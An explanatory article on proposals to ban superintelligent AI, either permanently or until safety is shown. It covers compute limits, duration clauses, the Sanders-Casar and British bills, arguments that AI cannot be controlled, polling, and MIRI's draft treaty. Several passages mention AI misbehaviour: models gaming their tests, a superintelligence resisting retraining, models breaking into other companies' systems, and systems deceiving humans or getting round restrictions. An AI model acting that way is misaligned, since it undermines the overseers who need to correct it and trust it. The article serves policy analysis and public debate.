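# Permanent or conditional: how long restrictions on dangerous AI would have to last, and what could end them

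## What AI restrictions are and how they can end

An AI restriction is a law, treaty or voluntary commitment that stops people from building or using certain artificial intelligence systems. The most far-reaching proposals concern superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some people want governments to ban it permanently, while others want a ban until someone can show that it would be safe. Critics of both proposals think a long ban will fail or do more harm than it prevents, and some would accept only a short delay.

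Much of the fear behind these proposals is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Engineers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then they test it. A model can do well in those tests because it has the intended aims or because it has learned what testers reward, and the two are hard to tell apart. If a weak model turns out to have the wrong aims, its developer can retrain it, but a superintelligent model might be able to prevent the retraining, so people who take the danger seriously want to establish what its aims would be before anyone builds it.

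A court would need a tighter definition than "better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks", and drafters have not settled on one. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a campaign group's draft of a British ban, would cover only systems that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It would not cover a program that surpassed every living mathematician but could do nothing else. An American bill would cover AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The word is also used loosely in politics. The News International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create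 federal AI agency* (2026) reports that Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly he was renaming AI "superintelligence".

### Why large training runs are the usual target

Nobody can inspect what researchers know, and code is easy to copy. Computers on the scale that leading AI models need are much harder to hide. Hence the interest in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that developers use to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Take an imaginary model with a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens:

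6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A single chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 4,750 years to do that much computation. A developer who wants the model in three months needs roughly 19,000 such chips working together, plus a building to house them and the electricity to run them.

Governments can track the computing power used to train AI. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, surveyed a 2023 debate about pausing AI among people who all thought AI was dangerous. They disagreed about most other things but roughly agreed on how a pause would work. Governments would ban models above some amount of training compute, monitor high-performance chips at home, and refuse to export them to countries that didn't join the pause. ControlAI proposes that British ministers list compute as a monitored resource. Large suppliers designated by ministers would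 then have to record who gets how much of it and, as far as they know, what for.

Compute measures the effort put into training, though, and is only a proxy for danger. Algorithmic progress (improvements in method) reduces the training compute needed for a given capability, so a limit fixed in FLOP allows more capable models each year. Presumably for this reason, the British draft also covers what models can do. It names four "precursor skills", including hacking and manipulating people, and requires developers to take precautions against improving them. It also criminalizes work towards AI that does AI research largely by itself.

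### Building and using

Most AI regulation applies only to how AI is used. In a written answer of 28 September 2026, Lord Wood of Anfield gave the British government's position that existing regulators deal with most AI systems "at the point of use" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). For example, a financial regulator might forbid banks to use a certain model to decide on loans. The model would still exist and do other work, and the regulator could change the rule if it turned out to be a bad one.

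A restriction on building a system applies before anyone can use it. Under ControlAI's draft, a person commits an offence by deliberately trying to develop a superintelligence, or by recklessly disregarding the risk of developing one. Good intentions are no defence, and the maximum sentence is life in prison. People who expect a finished superintelligence to escape human control see little point in rules on its use, since by then nobody could enforce them.

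The choice between restricting use and banning building also affects how much duration matters. Companies can break a rule on use many times while the regulator learns and catches up. If the supporters of a building ban are right about the danger, the ban must never fail for as long as the danger lasts. If they are wrong, every extra year of the ban withholds whatever good the technology would have done.

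### Four endings

A restriction may simply expire. A dated delay is a restriction meant to last until a set or expected date. For example, in the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a pause of "at least 6 months".

A restriction may end because its exit condition is met. An exit condition is a stated fact or decision that, once established, ends the restriction. A prohibition with an exit condition is a conditional ban, however long the condition takes to meet. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence asks for a conditional ban, a prohibition that lasts until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A permanent ban has no exit condition, and its drafters had no circumstances in mind under which it should end.

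A legislature can also repeal a restriction, or a country can withdraw from the treaty that contains it, even if the original conditions for lifting the restriction have not been met. A new majority could do either because it has lost patience.

Lastly, someone may break the ban. A ban fails only when someone builds the forbidden system. If a company begins a forbidden training run and inspectors shut it down in the third week, the ban has worked even though the company violated it. The system may also be built in another country. Under ControlAI's draft, work carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom is not an offence, so a British ban could hold in Britain while someone built a superintelligence elsewhere. The draft would also require ministers to seek a worldwide agreement.

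### How the length is written

Drafters have four main ways to specify how long a restriction lasts. The practical difference between them is what happens to the restriction if nobody makes a decision (the default rule).

| Duration clause | Example | If nobody decides anything |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | A pause written for exactly six months | It lapses |
| Until conditions are met | Statement on Superintelligence | It continues |
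| Periodic review | Emergency directions in ControlAI's draft | It depends on the clause; these lapse |
| Unlimited | The ban itself in ControlAI's draft | It continues |

If a government is too deadlocked or distracted to carry out a required review, the restriction may either lapse or stay in force, depending on how the law is written. ControlAI's draft contains both arrangements. A minister could order a company to halt work on a model whose skills were becoming dangerous, but the order would expire after six months at most unless the minister checked that the danger remained and gave Parliament reasons for renewing it. The minister would also have to re-examine the case for the precautions required of developers at least every six months, but those precautions would stay in force even if the review never happened.

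"Unlimited" is the term most likely to mislead, because in law it means that the text has no end date, not that the restriction will last for ever. The British Parliament could repeal a superintelligence ban by an ordinary majority, as it can any other Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described an American proposal as a "permanent ban", but permanence was what the sponsor wanted, and no Congress can guarantee it.

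A restriction written as temporary can also last longer than its text provides. Matthew Barnett, a participant in the 2023 debate, argued that temporary restrictions tend to stay in place. According to *Pause For Thought*, his examples included the halt to above-ground nuclear tests and various bans on genetic engineering. A restriction's duration clause therefore states the drafters' intention and the default rule, but these don't determine how long the restriction will actually last.

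### Conditions that start a pause and conditions that end one

The word "conditional" has caused a good deal of confusion in this field because people use it both for restrictions that start when a condition is met and for restrictions that end when one is met. In the 2023 debate, a "conditional pause" usually meant that developers would carry on until a model showed some dangerous ability, such as copying itself to new machines without help, and then stop. A conditional ban, as defined above, can begin at once and ends when its conditions are met.

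*Pause For Thought* describes several plans, two of which have very different start and end conditions. The "surgical pause" would start just before dangerous AI arrives, because alignment researchers learn more from more advanced models. It would last slightly less than the careful developers' lead over their rivals, so a two-year lead would allow a pause of just under two years, whether or not AI had become safe by then. The "regulatory pause" would start immediately and end once governments had set up an agency to monitor advanced models. That condition is easy to check, but it could be met even if nobody had learned how to align a superintelligence.

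Triggers and exit conditions also require different evidence. A single test in which the model does something dangerous can be enough to meet a trigger. An exit condition that concerns safety requires confidence that a system will not do dangerous things, even in situations nobody has tried yet. A proposal can therefore define its trigger precisely and still have a very vague exit condition.

### From six months to no date

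On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared, externally audited safety protocols to ensure that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but no leading lab paused.

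The letter was less clear than its headline about how long the pause should last. It set six months as a minimum, but another sentence gave no date and said developers should build powerful systems only once there is confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Taken literally, that sentence would have required the pause to continue past six months if there was still no such confidence.

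Some thought the request far too small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence for many years, declined to sign and wrote in TIME that the letter was "asking for too little to solve it". By that autumn, the six-month pause had little support left. *Pause For Thought* recounts that the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to argue for it, although many participants had signed the letter. Most expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Another worry was that chips would keep improving during the pause, so that progress would come in one jump afterwards.

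Calls for restrictions with no end date then spread from essays to petitions and, in 2026, to legislatures. The Statement on Superintelligence came out in 2025. In September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) combined a ban on superintelligence that had no end date with a pause on other advanced AI that would end once a new federal regulator had rules in place. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, had asked the prime minister to support the bill.

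Some people already defended a total stop in 2023, so opinion did not simply harden from a six-month pause to a permanent ban. The clearer changes are that different people are calling for a stop and that there are now draft statutes, with definitions and penalties that critics can challenge in detail.

### The law in December 2026

No country appears to have made it illegal to build superintelligence. It is hard to prove that no such law exists, but the people most likely to know of one do not seem to. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* said that a separate British proposal, for emergency powers to shut down data centres, might create the first legal definition of superintelligence anywhere if it passed. Sobel, who also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, said in its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country's approach to AI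 law is fit for purpose. He was arguing for new legislation and so was not neutral, but he probably would not have said this if he knew of a country with a ban that Britain could copy.

The American ban was still a proposal when Reason criticised it on 19 November. The British government opposes Sobel's bill, which was due for its second reading (the first full debate) on 13 November. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

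Some American states have disclosure laws for the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require them to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law that starts at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

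A developer could comply with such disclosure and audit duties and still build a superintelligence. Bans on building one exist only as drafts and petitions, and their supporters have not yet had to keep a ban in force. If a ban must hold until something changes, what could that change be, and can the ban last that long?

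## The case for a permanent ban

Anyone who wants a permanent ban has to show that no discovery, test result or change in public opinion should ever end it, which is a stronger claim than that superintelligence is dangerous now. Some supporters argue that nobody could ever control a superintelligence. Others object to handing the world over to machines, even benign ones. A more practical argument is that any exit condition gives AI companies something to lobby over.

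### Whether control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has done the most to develop the impossibility argument. In outline:

1. Building a superintelligence is acceptable only if people can control it for as long as it exists.
2. No method could give people that control, whatever researchers discover.
3. So developers can never reach a genuine safety milestone, and nobody should build a superintelligence.

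In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Yampolskiy illustrates four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under "explicit" control, the car stops immediately, in the middle of the highway. Under "implicit" control, it stops at the first safe place. Under "aligned" control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under "delegated" control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to a gym because it judges that exercise would be good for them. The better the car gets at looking after the passenger, the less the passenger decides, and Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot have full safety and full control together. He adds that explicit control leads to a paradox, because a machine ordered to disobey breaks the order whatever it does.

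The paradox shows only that there is one order nobody can carry out. The car example is more interesting, but it describes a trade-off. A car that stops safely when told to and otherwise lets the passenger choose the route gives most people what they mean by control.

Yampolskiy also relies on mathematical limits to what one program can determine about another. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, gives one such argument. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether running a given program would harm people. For any program P, one could write a new program that runs P in isolation and then does something harmful if P finishes. The new program would harm people exactly when P finishes, so the checker would also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program, so the checker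 cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to any property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

Engineers can still prove things about particular programs. In 2009 the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, published a machine-checked proof that its code met its specification, which was possible because they had designed the kernel with the proof in mind. A checker can also approve a program only when it finds a proof of safety and reject everything else. Rice's theorem guarantees that such a checker will reject some harmless programs, but the checker need never approve a harmful one. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a regulator from licensing AI on that basis.

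The obstacles to proving an AI system safe today are practical. A proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody has written one for "does not harm people", which depends on the world as well as on the program. Developers also train their models instead of designing them for inspection. These problems may last a very long time, but no theorem shows that they are permanent.

Yampolskiy has a better argument that doesn't need the theorems. He points out that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that a superintelligence can be controlled, and he thinks those who want to build one should have to provide it. He also compares a superintelligence that never makes a fatal mistake to a perpetual motion machine. Any small yearly chance of disaster becomes a near certainty over enough years. This is a good reason to demand extremely strong evidence, but the argument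 assumes that the yearly chance never falls towards zero. The same arithmetic also applies to a ban that has to hold for ever.

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and software engineer, and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, have a different argument, about evolution. Ellen set it out in *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* (2023):

1. AI that can survive without people must make and replace its own parts.
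2. The parts and programs will vary, and the variants that are better at persisting and spreading will become more common.
3. Machines do best in conditions that kill living things, such as the extreme heat of some factories or air without oxygen or moisture.
4. A control system would have to notice and correct every drift towards those conditions, but it can track only a small part of what the machinery does to its surroundings.
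5. So the machinery will eventually make the planet unlivable, whatever aims its designers gave it.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise. Computers can copy data with very few errors, and a superintelligence that wanted to keep its aims would have good reason to guard against drift. Ellen replies that error correction protects the code but can't predict all of the code's effects in a changing world. That is plausible, but a control system may only need to keep a few large-scale quantities, such as temperature and oxygen, within a livable range. The argument also doesn't include a rate, so "eventually" could mean fifty years or a million, and a risk a million years away would hardly settle the policy question.

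Even if one of these arguments succeeds, it doesn't by itself favour a permanent ban over a conditional one. If control is impossible, an honest and competent judge would never find that a developer had achieved it, so a ban that could end only with that finding would also last for ever. The two bans would have different outcomes only if the judge made a mistake or gave in to pressure. People who believe control is impossible therefore need a further argument about how exit conditions work in practice.

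### Objections that safety would not answer

Other opponents would refuse a superintelligence even if it were perfectly safe. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence would come to make the decisions that shape the future, even if it treated people well.
2. People who no longer govern themselves have lost something that comfort cannot replace.
3. Nobody could undo the change, and nobody has the right to impose it on everyone else.
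4. So nobody should build a superintelligence, whether or not it is safe.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) supports the first premise. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need their work, taxes and military service. If machines supply all of that, governments lose that reason to listen, even if every machine does exactly what its owner wants.

Commentators group together people here who hold rather different views. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, comes closest to a pure objection to replacement. Torres distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which our species dies out, from "final" extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Some AI enthusiasts fear only the second. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for instance, looked forward in *Mind Children* (1988) to machines as humanity's descendants.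 Torres regards that attitude as a form of support for human extinction. But Torres doesn't argue that humanity must last forever, and in *Human Extinction* (2023) sympathizes with the view that extinction is bad only because of how it comes about. On that view, the main wrong in replacement would be forcing it on people.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, told the National Conservatism Conference in 2025 that AI developers see humanity as a mere "bootloader" for superintelligence. He has also argued that talk of aligning AI with "human values" ignores how much people's values conflict, especially religious ones. His practical writing is more about how to stop development than whether a stop should ever end. Stop AI, an American protest group whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, does demand a permanent ban. Its main reason is the risk of extinction, but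 it also cites mass unemployment, so it belongs at least as much with those who doubt that control is possible.

The politicians behind the current bills also rely on arguments about control. Alex Sobel told the House of Commons that a superintelligence would be a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres", as Pinsent Masons reported. This objection would not apply to a safe superintelligence, which would not be rogue, so it is not an objection to machine rule in itself. Bernie Sanders came closer to the argument from consent when he said that "people throughout the world must determine that future", in a statement that Axios quoted.

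Consent is an awkward basis for a permanent ban. If building a superintelligence requires everyone's agreement, nobody will ever build one. But a ban also binds people who never agreed to it, including people with diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. Defenders can answer that a legislature can lift a ban, whereas nobody may be able to undo a superintelligence. That is a strong reason to impose a ban before consulting the public, but a weak reason to stop later generations from reconsidering it, since they have as much right to decide as we do. The demand for consent therefore supports a ban that lasts until the public agrees to end it, which is close to the proposal in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement.

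The objection to replacement is the only argument here that would support a permanent ban even if the judges were perfectly wise. But it rests on a view about what makes life worth living that many people don't share. It also depends on the first premise, because much of the objection would disappear if a safe superintelligence could work as a tool that left decisions to people.

### A rule with no exit to lobby over

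The bright-line argument needs no view about computability or the value of self-government:

1. An exit condition needs someone to judge whether developers have met it.
2. Companies that would profit from a favourable ruling have the money and expertise to influence the judge, and they need to win only once.
3. Nobody may be able to reverse a wrong ruling.
4. So a ban should have no exit condition.

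Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that two enemies can settle on using no poison gas without discussing it, but that an agreement to use some would have to specify how much, where and when.

The recent record of AI companies gives this argument some support. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each promised to halt or delay work if their technology outran their safeguards. The sponsors argue that none of them took meaningful steps to do so, even after their models broke into other companies' systems. These promises set conditions for starting a pause rather than ending one, and each company judged for itself whether the conditions had been met. An independent judge might do better. Still, the promises show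 how easily someone who would rather not stop can avoid a loosely worded condition.

However, a permanent ban can still be vague about what it forbids. Even without an exit condition to dispute, companies can argue over the definition of superintelligence, the enforcement budget or repeal.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI.

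The bill counts a system as superintelligence if it meets either of two definitions. In the summary that Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September, the first covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. The first definition seems to have become narrower before the bill was introduced. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) described the bill text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) likewise wrote of AI that "exceeds" human cognition.

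The ban extends to systems that show signs of approaching superintelligence. According to Reason, the bill lists six "precursor" characteristics and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call reports that they also include the ability to deceive humans or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

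The pause is a separate measure that would begin at once and, as Stan reported, apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. At the chip speed used in the earlier example, 3,200 chips would take about three months to perform that many operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, including a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

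Like the "regulatory pause" of the 2023 debate, this pause could end before anyone had learned to align a superintelligence. If Congress never funded the department, or a president never staffed it, the pause would continue. A president who disliked the pause could end it by quickly staffing the department with people who wrote lenient rules. The bill therefore combines a permanent ban with a pause whose end depends on administrative progress.

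Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. The government would have to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to stop other countries from building one.

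The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which falls short of supporting a permanent one. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

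Casar is already planning a narrower "skinny bill" for the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. In the interview that Reason cites, he said such work should not go ahead unchecked "until we have better control on the situation", which makes the restriction conditional. Sanders also defends the permanent ban mainly by pointing out that companies admit they are losing control of their models. That is a strong reason for a ban today, but it would no longer apply if the companies regained control.

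### Whether the American bill covers present models

Today's leading AI models probably already count as superintelligence under the wording of 3 September. They write software, do mathematics, and translate and analyse documents at least as well as most people, which is a broad range of cognitive tasks. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term generally means AI that equals human reasoning, and AI that did so across the board would count as superintelligence under a test of "match or exceed".

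A company could reply that "human performance" means the performance of the best experts, or that the range isn't broad enough while models still struggle with some ordinary tasks. A court would have to settle both points, and the clause about easy modification would make the company's position harder to defend. The later wording, as Stan reports it, is more demanding because a model must beat people in most domains, but there is no agreed list of domains.

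The precursor list makes the dispute over definitions less important. In their announcement, the sponsors claimed that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the list. Reason magazine therefore objects that the bill would ban AI already in use. The magazine also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research.

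The sponsors don't seem to want to abolish current AI. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. According to their summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so perhaps a company could keep a model by removing the forbidden ones. That might work for some kinds of hacking, but it would be much harder for AI research, which draws on the same programming and reasoning skills that make a model useful for other work.

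This matters more for a permanent ban than for a short one. The arguments above concern machines far beyond human ability, so they give little reason to permanently ban a model about as capable as a good professional. A law that did so would also create the pressure for exceptions that a bright line is meant to prevent.

### The British bill

Sobel introduced the British bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives backbenchers a few minutes to argue for a bill they propose. Campaigners drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement, though the version before Parliament may differ in detail from the group's published draft.

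The draft sets out no way for the ban to end. It has no expiry date, requires no review of the prohibition, and gives ministers no power to license a superintelligence that passes some test. The ban would also bind the Crown, so the government could not build one either. Ministers would have to seek a treaty, which should provide for inspections and for new countries to join, but the draft doesn't mention any circumstances in which the treaty's prohibition would end.

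ControlAI's draft law makes it difficult for a developer to escape the ban by proving that its system is safe. The definition of superintelligence covers AI that "can cause serious damage" to national security because it is able to overcome the authorities. A company that built an extremely capable system and proved it would never cause such damage could argue that the system isn't legally a superintelligence. But when deciding whether a developer was reckless, a court would consider precautions against creating a superintelligence and disregard precautions for managing the risks of one. Safety work could reduce the sentence, but it would not be a defence.

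Companies would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. After a conviction, the court would also have to order the destruction of the models, code and specialised equipment involved, except anything it needed as evidence.

The lawmakers backing the bill want Prime Minister Andy Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing", as Stan reported.

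### What could make a ban last

The main reply to all these proposals is that a later legislature can repeal a "permanent" ban, so something other than the statute must make it last.

One way to make a ban last is to put it in a constitution. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and repealing one takes the same majorities. Repeal is still possible, and the United States ended its constitutional ban on alcohol in 1933. Germany's constitution places a few principles, such as human dignity, beyond amendment. Nobody has come close to winning that kind of protection for a ban on superintelligence.

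A treaty would give countries more reason to stay in a ban, because withdrawing would alarm the others. Leaving out a withdrawal clause could also help. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no such clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A determined government could still break the treaty.

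Public morality may be a stronger support than either. Miller argued in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development* (2023) that stigma could work faster than regulation, because talented people avoid careers that their friends and families think shameful. Lobbyists can't amend a stigma, and it can outlast the politicians who passed a law. But legislators can't create a stigma by making a ban permanent, and it would have to take hold in every country able to build a superintelligence.

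Supporters of a permanent ban can fairly answer that the wording still affects how the ban would end. Under a conditional ban, a regulator might end it by finding that a developer had met the conditions, perhaps after a technical dispute that few voters followed. Without an exit condition, a majority of legislators would have to vote openly to allow superintelligence. That is an advantage if regulators are easier to capture than legislatures. But a conditional ban could offer the same protection if its exit condition included a legislative vote.

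## The case for a ban that lasts until safety is shown

Many supporters of a superintelligence ban expect it to end one day. They think the danger comes mostly from the fact that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Research might show how, but nobody can say whether that would take five years or fifty, so they want a ban with no fixed end date that lasts until the research succeeds.

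### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is both broad agreement among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

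The wording requires scientists to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, so a safe method that a careless company could skip would not be enough. The phrase "not lifted before" sets only minimum conditions for lifting the ban. Governments could lift it once both were met, but the signatories haven't promised to support that. Someone who wants a permanent ban can therefore sign without contradiction.

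Some signatories seem close to that position. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects their comments. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence a power that people could, by definition, neither understand nor control. If he is right, an honest scientific consensus on its safety will never form. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio instead discussed what researchers must work out to advance safely towards superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. All three support the proposal now, but they might well disagree once somebody claimed to have met its conditions.

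Other signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute had counted 134,015 signatures.

### "Not yet" and "never" in the polls

A petition measures how well a campaign recruits, so the institute also published a poll. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It found that 64% were "not bought in" to superhuman AI. This group included 30% of all respondents, who thought nobody should ever develop it. The other 34% wanted developers to go ahead only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for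 superintelligence ban*.

So a permanent ban had nearly as much support as a conditional one. The institute's press release obscured this. In it, Hardin said that 64% opposed superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe, which counts the "never" group as if they had said "not yet".

People were more flexible about less capable AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 17% said AI that performs as well as skilled human experts should never be developed, and 40% wanted a halt until it was proven safe and controllable.

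I wouldn't lean too heavily on any of these numbers.

Before giving their overall view, respondents read a description of each kind of AI and rated lists of its possible benefits and risks, including human extinction, which may have informed or alarmed them. Many also backed policies that are hard to reconcile. An immediate pause until safety is proven had 64% support, yet regulating AI like ordinary software was among the three most popular approaches. Nobody knows how many of the 30% would still say "never" after scientists announced a solution.

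In a later poll, the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 69% of 1,004 likely American voters agreed with a prohibition on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus and strong public support, and 9% disagreed. The poll had no separate "never" option, so people who wanted a permanent ban could have agreed too. The question also asked whether developers *can* build superintelligence safely, a weaker condition than the statement's "will".

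Public buy-in looks a long way off. In the 2025 poll, only 16% were content for superhuman AI development to continue under current conditions. If the 30% really meant "never", support could not rise above 70% unless some of them changed their minds. The statement's signatories have not said whether 70% would count as strong buy-in.

The institute has since made more detailed demands. In *Statement* (2026), its president, Anthony Aguirre, called on every country to license AI companies and make them guarantee, before development and again before release, that their systems are controllable and safe. He also wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement. Licensing would replace one worldwide decision about superintelligence with many decisions about particular systems. Its requirements could also be easier to meet, because a regulator might accept a guarantee that most scientists doubted.

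### A treaty to put the ban into practice

The most detailed plan for a conditional ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. In a 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues presented the treaty as an example of how the statement's prohibition could work in practice.

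The treaty limits how much computation developers may use in training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the American bill. It is also below the training compute of some models that were already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

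A separate rule would require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a monitored facility. At about 40% of an H100's peak speed, as in the earlier examples, 16 chips would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. Someone cheating with a small private cluster could therefore avoid the approval process quite easily but would struggle to reach the prohibited scale.

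That protection weakens as training methods improve, so the treaty also restricts research. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which it would monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

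The treaty's research restrictions could hold back the research that is supposed to end the ban. Alignment researchers study how models work, and what they learn can also help people build more capable ones. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the technical body could still authorise specialised training runs for narrow safety purposes. But its officials would have to judge which safety projects were worth the risk, and if they were too cautious, they could delay the discoveries that would make the ban unnecessary.

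### What would end the treaty

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in their field.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent people from misusing AI or spreading dangerous systems.
- A single, globally monitored project develops the AI with due caution.

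They say world leaders may also want solutions to mass unemployment, concentrated power and international instability. They offer all this tentatively and leave the details open to debate.

Under these requirements, even if researchers learned to align a superintelligence perfectly, the restrictions would remain until governments had also dealt with misuse and set up the joint project. That makes sense if a company or dictator could use an obedient superintelligence to seize power. But the ban could then outlast the danger that mainly motivated it, and each extra condition gives somebody another reason to keep it.

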